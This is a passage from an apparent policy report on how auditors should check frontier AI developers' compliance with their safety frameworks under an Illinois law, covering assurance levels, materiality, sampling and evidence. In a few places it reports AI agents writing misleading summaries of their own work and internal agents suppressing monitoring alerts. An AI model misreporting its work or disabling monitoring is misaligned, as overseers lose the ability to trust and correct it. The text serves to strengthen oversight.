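For reasonable assurance, the auditor breaks each statement into the separate ways it could be false and designs tests for them. Under limited assurance, the auditor goes beyond the planned work only when something looks wrong, and must then investigate until the evidence shows either that a serious error is unlikely or that there is one. Limited assurance covers a wide range. The IAASB puts its lower end just above a level that raises readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", and its upper end just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports with the same wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

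If a frontier developer released 12 models or major updates in a year, promised a weapons test before each, and skipped one, an auditor who checked three releases at random would have a 25 percent chance of finding the breach. Checking nine would raise the chance to 75 percent, and checking eleven would raise it to only 92 percent. Auditors can sample invoices because one bad invoice among 10,000 seldom matters, but one skipped weapons test could matter a great deal. Reasonable assurance about release conditions therefore practically means checking every release, which is affordable when there are only a dozen.

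The Illinois General Assembly did not name a level of assurance. But the audit report must describe "whether" the developer substantially complied, and the lead auditor must certify the results. Limited assurance, a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention, doesn't really establish whether the developer complied, so reasonable assurance fits the text better.

An auditor can also use both levels in one engagement, as long as readers can tell which level applies to each part. For example, a developer might get reasonable assurance on the framework it designates under the act and limited assurance on a broader voluntary policy that would otherwise get little outside checking, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

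### What counts as material

Auditors of company accounts usually start by setting a threshold for material errors, commonly 5 percent of profit before tax. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the threshold is $10 million. The auditor plans the work around a lower figure, perhaps $7.5 million, to leave room for errors that the tests miss. If the auditor finds that the company overstated its stock by $3 million and its sales by $8 million, each error is below the $10 million threshold, but together they overstate profit by $11 million. The company must correct its accounts or accept a report with reservations.

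The percentage is only a starting point. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, warned against relying on it alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment.

This method works because every error is measured in dollars, so the auditor can add the errors up and compare the total with something investors care about. Breaches of a safety framework, such as a late report or a disabled monitoring system, have no common unit, so an auditor can't add them up.

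An auditor could try to put a dollar value on a breach by estimating the harm it might cause. Suppose skipping a test raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected loss rises by $100,000, so an auditor using the $10 million threshold would treat the breach as trivial. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same increase in probability adds $100 million to the expected loss, ten times the threshold. The result depends on the size of the worst case and on a probability that nobody has a defensible way to estimate. Profit is also the wrong comparison, because the people at risk are mostly not shareholders. If the threshold were a percentage of profit, a more profitable developer could take bigger risks with other people's lives before its auditor had to object.

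Sustainability auditors have partly dealt with this problem. They must *determine* a materiality threshold for numbers, such as tonnes of emissions, but only *consider* materiality for descriptions in words. An AI auditor will mostly be considering materiality, and needs some rules to do it consistently.

Counting breaches is the simplest rule, but it ignores how serious each breach is. If a developer could break 5 percent of its framework's 40 promises and still pass, it could skip the weapons test and release the model without approval.

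A better rule would treat as material any breach of a release condition, meaning anything the framework says must happen before a model goes to customers or into wide internal use. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute. It correctly counts a skipped weapons test as material, and it does not count Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024, which concerned a periodic round of tests. But it is too harsh when an executive approves a release by telephone and signs the form an hour late. More seriously, it doesn't cover failures after release. A company that switched off its monitoring for two weeks, or left its model weights on an unprotected server, would not have breached a release condition. Developers could also respond to the rule by writing fewer release conditions.

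The auditor could ask instead whether the breach removed a protection that the framework promised against a catastrophic risk. That would count the monitoring failure and excuse the late signature. This standard requires more judgement, and the developer will be tempted to argue that nothing bad happened. The auditor should therefore judge the breach by what the company knew at the time. If engineers skip a test, release the model and get a reassuring result when they run the test a month later, that result does not excuse the breach, because the company did not have it at release.

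An auditor could combine the two rules. The auditor would presume that a breach of a release condition is material, and would have to explain in the report any decision that it was not. For other breaches, the auditor would ask whether a protection was missing. Repeated small breaches of the same control would count together, since a control that keeps failing does not work. Any breach that staff concealed would be material whatever its size, for the same reason that a small illegal payment is material in accounts. The engagement letter should set out these rules before either side knows the findings.

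No rule of this kind would have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about what the framework required, not how much a breach mattered.

### "Substantially complied" and "material deviations"

The Illinois act does not define either phrase. In other areas of law, substantial compliance usually means meeting a requirement's essential purpose despite minor defects. Section 10 is meant to manage catastrophic risk, so a deviation that could make a catastrophic incident more likely would probably count as "material", while a missing contact form on a website probably would not.

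It is less clear how substantial compliance and material deviations fit together. They could be opposites, so that a single material deviation means the developer did not substantially comply. Or the auditor could answer an overall question about the year and then list the serious exceptions, so that a developer could have one material deviation and still have substantially complied. The second reading fits the text better, because the report has to describe compliance in every case but material deviations only "if applicable". It also lets the auditor distinguish a company that failed once and fixed the problem from one whose controls failed all year.

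Developers will like the second reading, and it could easily be abused. An auditor should not write "substantially complied" if the company released a dangerous model without the protections it had promised, even if it kept its commitments for the rest of the year. The published summary should mention any material deviation in the same sentence as the overall conclusion, because many readers will read no further.

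Substantial compliance does not protect a developer from a fine, because the act makes no exception for minor breaches of a framework. The attorney general could therefore sue over a breach that the auditor considered immaterial.

### Which professional standards apply

Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" as the name of a specific set of rules for auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as confirming debts with customers and watching a stock count. A frontier developer's safety framework is not a financial statement, so auditors cannot follow those rules literally when auditing it.

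A court would probably read the phrase in its ordinary sense, as standards that competent auditors generally accept. Any other reading would make the requirement senseless and hard to reconcile with the demand for experience with experts on frontier models. But several sets of standards could fit the ordinary sense.

Accountants would most naturally use the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which cover conclusions on subjects other than financial statements. Under these standards, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, but accountants can't do a review of compliance with a specified law. An accounting firm that uses the standards for an Illinois audit would therefore have to give reasonable assurance. Only licensed accountants can issue reports under the standards, so METR could contribute to such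 an audit but couldn't sign the report.

ISAE 3000, the international attestation standard, allows both limited and reasonable assurance. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use it if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality. It therefore suits an evaluator leading an audit, though the evaluator could also use it to justify doing less work.

Auditors could also use the US Government Accountability Office's standards for performance audits. Government auditors use them to examine whether a programme follows its rules, why any failures occurred, and what would improve it. The Illinois report must likewise explain deviations and recommend improvements, and auditors don't need an accounting licence to do performance audits. But most companies and their customers have never seen a performance audit report and might not know how much confidence to place in it.

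Legislators could solve much of the problem by replacing "auditing" with "attestation" and adding "at a reasonable level of assurance". Until they do, auditors should name the standard in both the engagement letter and the report.

### What happened when Europe required sustainability audits

The European Union's rules on sustainability reporting are the closest recent case of a government requiring outside assurance on something other than financial accounts. A 2022 directive required large companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions and to obtain limited assurance on those reports. The first companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 data, according to Accountancy Europe (2026). The European Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026, and could then adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found that level feasible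 for auditors and companies.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of a simplification package, keeps limited assurance of sustainability reports compulsory but drops the planned move to reasonable assurance. The Commission has until July 2027 to adopt standards for limited assurance and no longer has to adopt any for reasonable assurance. The stated reason for dropping that requirement was to avoid increasing companies' costs. The directive also narrows the reporting duty to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees.

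Companies had complained about the work of assurance providers, and legislators accepted that the lack of a common standard contributed to the problems. Member states could apply their own standards in the meantime, so the first companies went through assurance more than two years before the new deadline for a European standard. Another complaint was that auditors were inadvertently encouraging companies to report unnecessary information. Auditors who fear being blamed for an omission have little reason to advise a client to leave something out.

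The IAASB had meanwhile written a standard for this work, ISSA 5000, which draws on ISAE 3000 and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. By November 2025, Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Mexico and Pakistan had adopted it, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), and many other bodies, including the AICPA, were adopting or aligning with it. Its requirements fill 38 pages for limited assurance and 39 for reasonable assurance, so the two levels differ almost entirely in how much work the auditor does under each requirement.

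ISSA 5000 is open to all assurance practitioners, not only accountants, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). Engineering and consulting firms have long competed with accountants for this work where the law allows it. In the EU, the company's financial auditor is the default choice, though member states may permit other providers. The 2026 directive made it easier for audit firms to qualify, because they now need at least one approved partner with sustainability credentials rather than having to meet the fuller conditions for auditing accounts.

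The evidence that assurance improves the reports is encouraging but weak. In 2012 Moroney, Windsor and Aw compared large Australian companies that had bought assurance on their environmental disclosures with others that had not. The assured disclosures were better, and it made no clear difference whether an accountant or a consultant had checked them. In 2018 Ballou and colleagues found that companies with assurance were more likely to correct figures from earlier years, which suggests that the checkers were finding mistakes. But the assured companies in both studies had chosen to buy assurance, and a company that takes reporting seriously is more likely both to hire a checker and to write a good report, so neither study can show how much a compulsory check would improve the report of a reluctant company.

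The main lesson for legislators is that a promised later move to reasonable assurance may never happen, so those who want it for AI should require it from the start. The cost argument that prevailed in Europe is much weaker here, because the EU rules covered thousands of companies of very different sizes, while an Illinois audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The European experience also suggests that auditors and developers should use 2027 to agree on common methods, since Illinois has required an audit without writing a standard for it.

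Sustainability audits are only a partial precedent for safety audits. A sustainability auditor checks a company against reporting standards that the company didn't write, and can recalculate many of the figures from fuel bills. For most of a safety framework, an auditor will have no outside standards to apply and won't be able to check the claims by recalculation.

### The four levels proposed for AI

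In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which runs from a short examination of one system to permanent monitoring of a whole company. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with and without some safeguards; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
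| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in systems not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
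| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on the computer chips; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

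AALs don't correspond exactly to the accountants' two levels. Accountants grade their confidence in a particular conclusion, however narrow. An auditor could give reasonable assurance in a single afternoon that a company published a report by its deadline. An AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examined and whether the auditor could have caught deliberate deception. Readers who see "limited assurance" in an AI report will need to know which scale the auditor used, particularly since Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit in some other fields.

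AAL-1 is not enough for an Illinois audit, because it supports a conclusion about one system and the auditor has to report on the conduct of the whole company. AAL-2 comes closer. It would cost about $1 million, roughly the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit, so a developer that cared only about money might be tempted to skip the audit once.

Accountants giving reasonable assurance have to consider fraud as well as honest mistakes, but even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the systems examined are representative. The auditor could narrow this gap by checking every release and comparing the company's list of models with its computing records, though a company determined to hide a training run could falsify those records. The audit report should therefore state that its conclusion depends on the company having disclosed all its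 frontier models.

Moving up to AAL-3 would require better technology and a different source of funding. Brundage and his co-authors would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at that level, whereas Illinois developers will normally pay their own auditors.

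## Collecting evidence that the framework was followed

An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10 and must also assess its internal controls in detail. A developer can comply despite weak controls. For example, all ten of its releases in a year might have had the promised review because one manager made sure of it, even though nothing in the company's systems would have stopped a release without one. Since 2004, auditors of large listed American companies have similarly checked both whether the accounts are right and whether the procedures behind them work. Once somebody has turned the framework into controls, an auditor of an AI developer can borrow most of their method.

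### The audit of internal control under section 404

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, management must assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and the auditors of larger companies must attest to that assessment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for such audits. The current standard, *AS 2201* (2007), replaced a more laborious version from 2004.

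The auditor starts with the accounts and works back to the procedures. For each important figure, the auditor asks what could go wrong. The furniture maker in the earlier example could count the same pallet twice, or value sofas that nobody wants at full cost. The auditor then looks for controls that would prevent or catch each error, and tests enough of them to cover that error. If two controls catch the same error, testing one is normally enough. Company-wide controls, such as a board committee that supervises the accounts, affect how much testing the others need.

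The auditor next does a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the accounts with the same documents and software the staff use. At each step, the auditor asks the people there what they are supposed to do. Questions that go beyond that transaction help the auditor find steps where a control is missing.

The auditor tests both the design and the operation of each chosen control. For design, the auditor checks whether the control would prevent or detect a serious error if someone with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. For operation, the auditor checks whether the control works that way in practice and whether the person carrying it out has that authority and competence. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest, as asking people, watching them, reading documents and performing the control again. Asking people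 is never enough by itself. The auditor also cannot infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts.

Finally, the auditor grades any flaws in the company's controls. A deficiency is any flaw in a control's design or operation that could let an error through. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past the controls. The grade depends on the errors a flaw could allow, so a faulty stock count is a weakness even if the stock figure was right. Another control can make up for the flaw if it is precise enough to catch a material error. If the auditor finds even one material weakness, it must give an adverse opinion on the controls.

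The opinion in these audits describes the controls as of a single date, usually the end of the year, so a company that repairs a broken control in the autumn can still get a clean opinion. This suits AI badly, because a model released in March without its safety review would have been in customers' hands for months by the time the control was repaired. An auditor of an AI developer therefore has to test the whole period, including controls the developer has since replaced.

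### What section 404 has cost and achieved

According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the median company paid $219,000 (13 percent) more in audit fees in the year it first needed the attestation. The increase generally levelled off afterwards. The figure comes from 98 companies that may not be typical, and auditors do not bill separately for this work. A board member at one company told the GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements, but PCAOB officials said the standard had not changed since 2007.

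Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, those with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million a year internally. Small companies spend more relative to their size. Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told a hearing the company had spent $11 million on the attestation requirement. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue could afford sums of this size.

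The benefits of this spending are harder to establish. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. The other 66 percent had favourable opinions, which the auditors revised after the problem became public. In a separate study of 127 accounting frauds, auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 28 percent of cases. So the warnings have some value, but auditors missed about two cases in three.

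Comparisons between companies that need the attestation and those that do not are less encouraging. From 2014 to 2016, small exempt companies made material corrections to their accounts at an average rate of 2.5 percent a year. The rate was 2.7 percent for companies in the next size group, which needed the attestation. Both figures exclude recently listed companies, which had higher rates. Smaller companies may have simpler accounts, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a large benefit from attestation would probably have shown up.

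Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware told the hearing that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", because a company with strong controls can still misreport. His point applies at least as well to AI, where a perfect record of approvals doesn't show that the weapons tests were any good. Cunningham (2025) also argued in written testimony that active investors often find these reports redundant, while passive investors rely on them as general guardrails. The public is more like the passive investors, because it has no better source of information about a developer's conduct.

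The requirement has also narrowed over time. Congress exempted small companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exempted some low-revenue companies in 2020. *SOX 404(b) Changes*, an article by the accounting firm Frazier Deeter, describes an SEC proposal that could exempt many more. Legislators who require AI audits should expect similar pressure for exemptions once developers start paying for the audits.

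### One release control, step by step

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model until a named officer has reviewed the results of the model's dangerous-capability tests. The auditor begins by listing what could go wrong, as in a financial audit. Engineers could test one version and ship a later one. Sales staff could give an important customer access before the review. The officer might see a one-page summary that omits the worst result, or sign off only after the launch. Someone might label a new model an "update" to avoid the review.

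Suppose also that the developer has three controls against these failures:

- The release software refuses to make a model available without a recorded approval.
- The software compares a fingerprint of the approved model with that of the model about to ship. (A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.)
- Every month, someone outside the release team compares the list of models that customers can use with the list of approvals.

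The auditor can ignore the reminder emails to staff, because the software block covers the same risk more reliably. But none of the three controls deals with the incomplete summary, so the auditor has already found a gap in the design.

For the walkthrough, the auditor should pick a release that staff rushed and follow it from the finished training run to the first customer. The auditor should ask the engineer who switched the model on what would have happened if the approving officer had been unreachable. If the engineer says that two colleagues can override the release block, the auditor has found a bypass that may not be documented.

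The test of design also covers whether the officer is in a position to act on the results. A review held an hour before a launch that the chief executive has already announced is a poor control, however careful it is, unless the officer can stop the launch. The officer also needs to understand the results, or to have an adviser who does and who doesn't report to the head of the product.

To test whether the approval process worked in practice, the auditor compares the time of each approval with the time of the first outside request to the model, to check that approval came first. The auditor then reads the full results in the files the officer had, applies the framework's threshold and checks whether the decision follows. The auditor also asks when the officer last sent a model back. An officer who approved ten releases within minutes may have had easy cases or may not have read the files.

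A late signature on a genuine approval is a minor fault. If engineers used the override twice and nobody reviewed the results, the control has a material weakness, even if both models proved harmless. The monthly comparison would not make up for the missing reviews, because it might take three weeks to reveal an unapproved model, and a customer could use the model extensively in that time.

### Records and how they can mislead

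Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer could request into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself. Procedural sources include approval tickets and process documents, operational ones include interviews and staff messages, and technical ones include system logs and test results. Structural sources are the easiest to collect but reveal the least, since a committee's minutes can be in perfect order while engineers ignore its decisions.

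| Record | What the auditor can learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tickets | Who approved which model, and when | Staff may have created or edited a ticket after the launch |
| Release and billing logs | When outsiders first used the model | Private previews may run on a separate system |
| Test results and transcripts | The scores, and how the model reached them | The file may hold only the most convenient of several runs |
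| Model fingerprints | Whether the tested model is the one that shipped | Safeguards can change while the model file stays the same |
| Committee minutes | That a discussion took place | "The results were noted" may cover an hour's argument or none |
| Staff messages | Doubts, pressure and shortcuts | People may move sensitive conversations to calls |
| Interviews | How the work is really done | Employees may fear retaliation, or have rehearsed |
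| Confirmation from outside evaluators | What they tested and when they delivered it | They may hope for another contract |
| Signed statement from management | That managers accept responsibility and have disclosed known flaws | It is only management's word |

To find releases that skipped approval, an auditor should start from the releases rather than the approval tickets. Matching each ticket to a release will never reveal a release that had no ticket. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, similarly advises auditors looking for unrecorded sales to start from shipping documents. At an AI developer, the auditor would start from every model that answered an outside request during the year and trace each one back to its approval.

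Some evidence will come from other people's audits. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company relies on that company to guard the machines that hold its model weights. Under AS 2201, the auditor of such a client may use a report by the cloud company's own auditor, after checking the report's dates and scope and that auditor's reputation. A report that covers only the design of the controls does not show that they operated. The controls covered in these reports often work only if the client does its part, for example by closing the accounts of employees who leave, and the auditor has to check that separately.

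Many companies delete logs and messages on a schedule, so an auditor hired in December may find none left from February. The developer should appoint the auditor before the year begins, and on the first day the auditor should send the developer a list of records to preserve.

### How many items to examine

Suppose a control fails at random in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* randomly chosen items all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

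*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 25 clean items, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11 percent. A control that fails one time in nine would still produce 25 clean items about 5 percent of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent at the same confidence level, the auditor needs 59 clean items, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

Large accounting firms work within this range. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six of them in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. Those that gave figures mostly wanted 90 to 95 percent confidence, expected no failures and would tolerate a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent, which implies samples of 22 to 59. The inspector general of the US housing department sets similar limits for the independent accountants who audit participants in the department's programmes, and requires them to accept no failures in the sample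 (HUD OIG, 2011).

Auditors can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate in invoices but not in reviews of weapons tests. PCAOB rules require an auditor who can't justify accepting any uncertainty to examine every item, which means all ten releases for a developer with ten a year. Customary sample sizes would be dangerously small here. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives them as two items for a monthly control, eight for a weekly one and 30 for a daily one. If seven of the ten releases had skipped the review, an auditor who picked two at random would still have about a 7 percent chance of finding that both had been reviewed.

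Examining all ten releases shows what happened that year, as long as the list is complete, but it is much weaker evidence about the next release. Even if all ten are clean, the upper bound on the underlying failure rate is 26 percent, so the process could still fail about one time in four. That bound assumes that every release carries the same risk, which is generous because a team racing to match a rival's launch is more likely to cut corners.

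Confidence in the next release must therefore come mainly from the design of the control. If software blocks unapproved models, the auditor can try to release a dummy model without approval through every route staff could use, as often as seems useful. The auditor can't test an officer's judgement this way, because the officer would notice 59 fake models.

Sampling is more useful for controls that operate thousands of times a year, such as the review of alerts from a monitoring system. But if an auditor samples 59 of 5,000 alerts and finds no failures, nearly 250 of the 5,000 could still have been reviewed improperly or not at all. Lowering that limit to 1 percent of alerts takes a sample of 299 with no failures. The auditor can do better by running a script over all 5,000 to find any that staff closed late or never opened, and then sampling only to judge how well staff handled the rest.

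An auditor who finds a failure in a sample can enlarge the sample, test a second control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the first control failed. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed sometimes double the sample and accept the control if no more failures appear, but another seldom does because it expects to find more. With ten releases there is no larger sample to draw, so only the last two options remain. If the developer has lost the records for one release, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a failure, as the PCAOB does with sampled items that an auditor cannot examine.

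### Evidence peculiar to AI developers

The auditor should examine the log behind each test score. The log should identify the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and how the answers were marked. The auditor should also ask for every run, including abandoned ones, and compare the list with the records of computing time. Otherwise, a developer could run a test six times and file only the lowest score, which would be misleading even though its log was genuine. The auditor should also check how refusals were marked. If a model declined to answer 80 of 200 questions about pathogens and the software marked those refusals as wrong answers, the score understates what the model knows. Whether that breaks the framework depends on what the developer promised about testing without safeguards.

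Safeguards are often settings stored in files. One file might determine how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it, and another might list the customers exempt from the filter. An engineer can change either in minutes, so a screenshot taken on the day of the audit shows only that day's settings. The auditor needs the full history of changes, with the name of whoever approved each one.

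Financial auditors may rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the program has not changed since and the company's controls over program changes are sound. This shortcut works poorly for AI filters. The PCAOB warns that a program can also depend on separate data, such as a table of interest rates. An AI filter depends on its settings, its list of exemptions and the model it protects, any of which may change monthly. A program that calculates interest also gives the same answer every time, whereas a filter designed to catch 97 percent of dangerous requests will miss 3 percent even when it works as intended. To test it, the auditor needs a large set of varied requests, including some that the developer has not seen.

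Records made by AI agents are a newer problem. An agent may run the tests, summarise the results for the officer and write the entry stating that the officer's questions were answered. An auditor would look for evidence to confirm an employee's account of their own work. An agent's account deserves no more trust, and arguably less, because agents can write a fluent summary of work they did badly or not at all. Under AS 2201, auditors should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are, and an agent reporting on its own task has low objectivity.

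The auditor can corroborate such entries with logs that the agent has no permission to alter. To identify those logs, the auditor should ask which accounts the agents use and what those accounts can write to or delete. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, so a month without alerts may mean that nothing happened or that something switched them off. If the framework names a human reviewer, the auditor should also check which records that person opened. An officer who read only an agent's summary may have met the framework's wording, but the control then depends on whether anyone compares the summaries with the transcripts.

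### Running a test again

In a financial audit, the strongest evidence comes from performing a control again. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is rerunning a test, though the results will rarely match exactly. Suppose the framework sets a threshold of 65 percent on a test of weapons knowledge. The developer recorded 62 percent on 200 questions and released the model without extra protections. The auditor runs 200 fresh questions of the same difficulty and gets 66 percent. Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of about 3.4 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so chance could easily explain the four-point gap. The gap would have to be about ten points to be good evidence that something was wrong with the original score.

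The auditor therefore can't accuse the developer of recording a false result. But the rerun shows that a score of 62 was too close to the threshold of 65 to establish that the model was below it, so the auditor can recommend a margin.

An auditor can rerun a test only if the developer has kept the model, the test questions, the software and the settings, and a company that has withdrawn a model may have deleted some of them. The auditor also has to use the methods that were available at the time of the original test. If better prompting techniques in 2029 bring out abilities that nobody could have found in 2028, the developer may have a safety problem, but it did not break its promise to run the test.

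### Protecting evidence while using it

Developers have reason to worry that thieves could get in through auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions used in other sensitive industries, such as vetting the auditor's staff, giving each person access only to what their task requires, using supervised reading rooms and logging every file the auditor opens.

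Each precaution has a drawback for the audit. A log of opened files shows the developer which release interests the auditor, and an escort who sits in on interviews will hear which employees complain. The people who keep the log and provide the escorts should therefore come from outside the audited teams. Employees have other reasons to hold back. Some believe that speaking up changes nothing, and some worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements. Written permission from the company to speak freely to the auditor, followed by private interviews, would remove at least the legal obstacle.

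The Illinois act lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes and from copying, retaining or removing materials, which creates a problem that legislators may not have intended. Auditors normally keep enough evidence for another auditor to see how they reached their conclusion. Under the strictest rules a developer could impose, the auditor would have only a conclusion and what they remembered of the evidence. If someone later questioned the report, the audited company would hold all the evidence. The act exempts auditors' work papers from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected such papers to exist. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but it does not have to keep the underlying evidence, such as logs and transcripts, unless some other duty covers them.

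A reasonable compromise is to leave the sensitive files on the developer's premises, in storage that neither side can open alone. The auditor takes away a list of the files with a fingerprint of each. Nobody can learn the contents from the fingerprints, but anyone who opens the files later can use them to check whether the files have changed. The auditor should also keep written notes on each test, leaving out the dangerous details. For example, a note could record that the officer approved a model nine hours after its release, which would not help a weapon maker or a competitor.

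### When restricted access should prevent a conclusion

Under AS 2201, an auditor whose client restricts the work must withdraw or issue a disclaimer, a statement that the auditor expresses no opinion. Management's refusal to sign the written statement of responsibility counts as a restriction. The auditor can disclaim without finishing the work once it is clear that the evidence will not be enough, but must still report any material weakness already found. The auditor also must not list the work that was done, because the list might reassure readers. An auditor under the Illinois act could not follow that rule, because the act requires every report to describe the method and the information reviewed.

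AS 2201 does not govern AI audits, and applying it literally would require auditors to disclaim an opinion whenever their access to evidence was restricted. It makes more sense to separate limits on handling evidence from limits on seeing it. An auditor who reads the full transcripts of a weapons test in a locked room, without a telephone, has seen the evidence. An auditor who receives only the scores has not, and should look for another way to establish the same fact, such as having a specialist with a government security clearance read the transcripts and answer the auditor's questions about them.

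If the auditor has no way to get the evidence, the decision depends on what is missing. Missing evidence about a minor procedure might justify a reservation about that procedure alone. The auditor should give no overall conclusion if the missing evidence concerns whether a release condition was met or whether the list of models is complete. For instance, a developer that shares its files on released models but refuses to share those on internal ones has prevented the auditor from examining a risk that its framework must cover.

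The Illinois auditor has to describe whether the developer substantially complied, so a disclaimer saying that the auditor cannot tell may not satisfy the act. The developer would also have paid for an audit and received something close to a public accusation. Some auditors will be tempted to accept thin evidence to avoid this, particularly in December, when the report is almost finished. They should ask for the most sensitive material in the first month, when they still have time to negotiate or resign if the developer refuses.

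## Judging whether following the framework keeps the risk low

An auditor who sees all the evidence and finds that a developer kept every promise in its framework still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. That depends on what the model can do, who can use it and what would stop them from causing harm. A model can also be safe even if its developer broke a step of the framework.

The examples below are invented, apart from Anthropic's late tests. In the invented ones, the developer's framework requires a weapons-knowledge test before each release and extra protections for any model that scores 65 percent or more.

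| | The risk was low | The risk was too high |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework | Skilled testers spend weeks trying to draw out weapons knowledge. The model scores 20 percent, and the company releases it. | The company runs the promised test, but its testers use one simple prompt. The model scores 40 percent, and the company releases it without extra protections. Better prompting would have produced a score of 80 percent. |
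| The developer broke its framework | Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024 and considered the added risk minimal. | The company skips the test to match a rival's launch. Its model can guide a novice through making a weapon. |

A compliance auditor would probably pass the company with the weak test. The log shows that the company tested the right version before release and that the score was below the threshold. Unless the framework specifies how hard the testers must try, the company has kept its promise. Researchers call this effort "elicitation", and poor elicitation is common enough that Anthropic has reported a case of its own. One of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it before release. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it had no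 confidence in the results because the model was so clearly under-elicited. The low score was therefore not evidence that the model was safe, though nothing suggests that it was dangerous.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does not settle the question either. By the sampling formula for controls, 50 model-years without a catastrophe would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 6 percent a year. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 model-years, and even that assumes all models are equally dangerous.

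### How financial auditors handle uncertain figures

Auditors of company accounts already sign opinions on figures that depend on the future. Suppose a bank has lent $200,000 to each of 10,000 home buyers. In a typical year 1 percent of them stop paying, and the bank loses 30 percent of each bad loan, so it sets aside $6 million. The auditor checks the loan records and the assumptions, perhaps makes a separate estimate, and decides whether $6 million is reasonable. If a recession pushes the loss to $15 million, the auditor has not necessarily done anything wrong, because the estimate may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

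Auditors treat fair values similarly. If the furniture maker owns a stake in a private timber company, its accounts may have to show what a buyer would have paid for the stake on 31 December. No such sale took place, so the auditor looks at what buyers paid for similar companies. Auditors also consider whether a company is a "going concern", meaning roughly whether it can survive another year. They examine its cash, debts and plans. Under American auditing standards, the auditor is not responsible for predicting the future, and a company's collapse soon after a clean report does not by itself prove that the audit was bad.

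Readers can accept these opinions because the estimates are well supported. The bank has decades of records of unpaid loans. Buyers and sellers set prices for timber companies. Accountants largely agree on the methods, and the real figure is often known within a year or so, which lets the auditor spot a management team that always guesses low.

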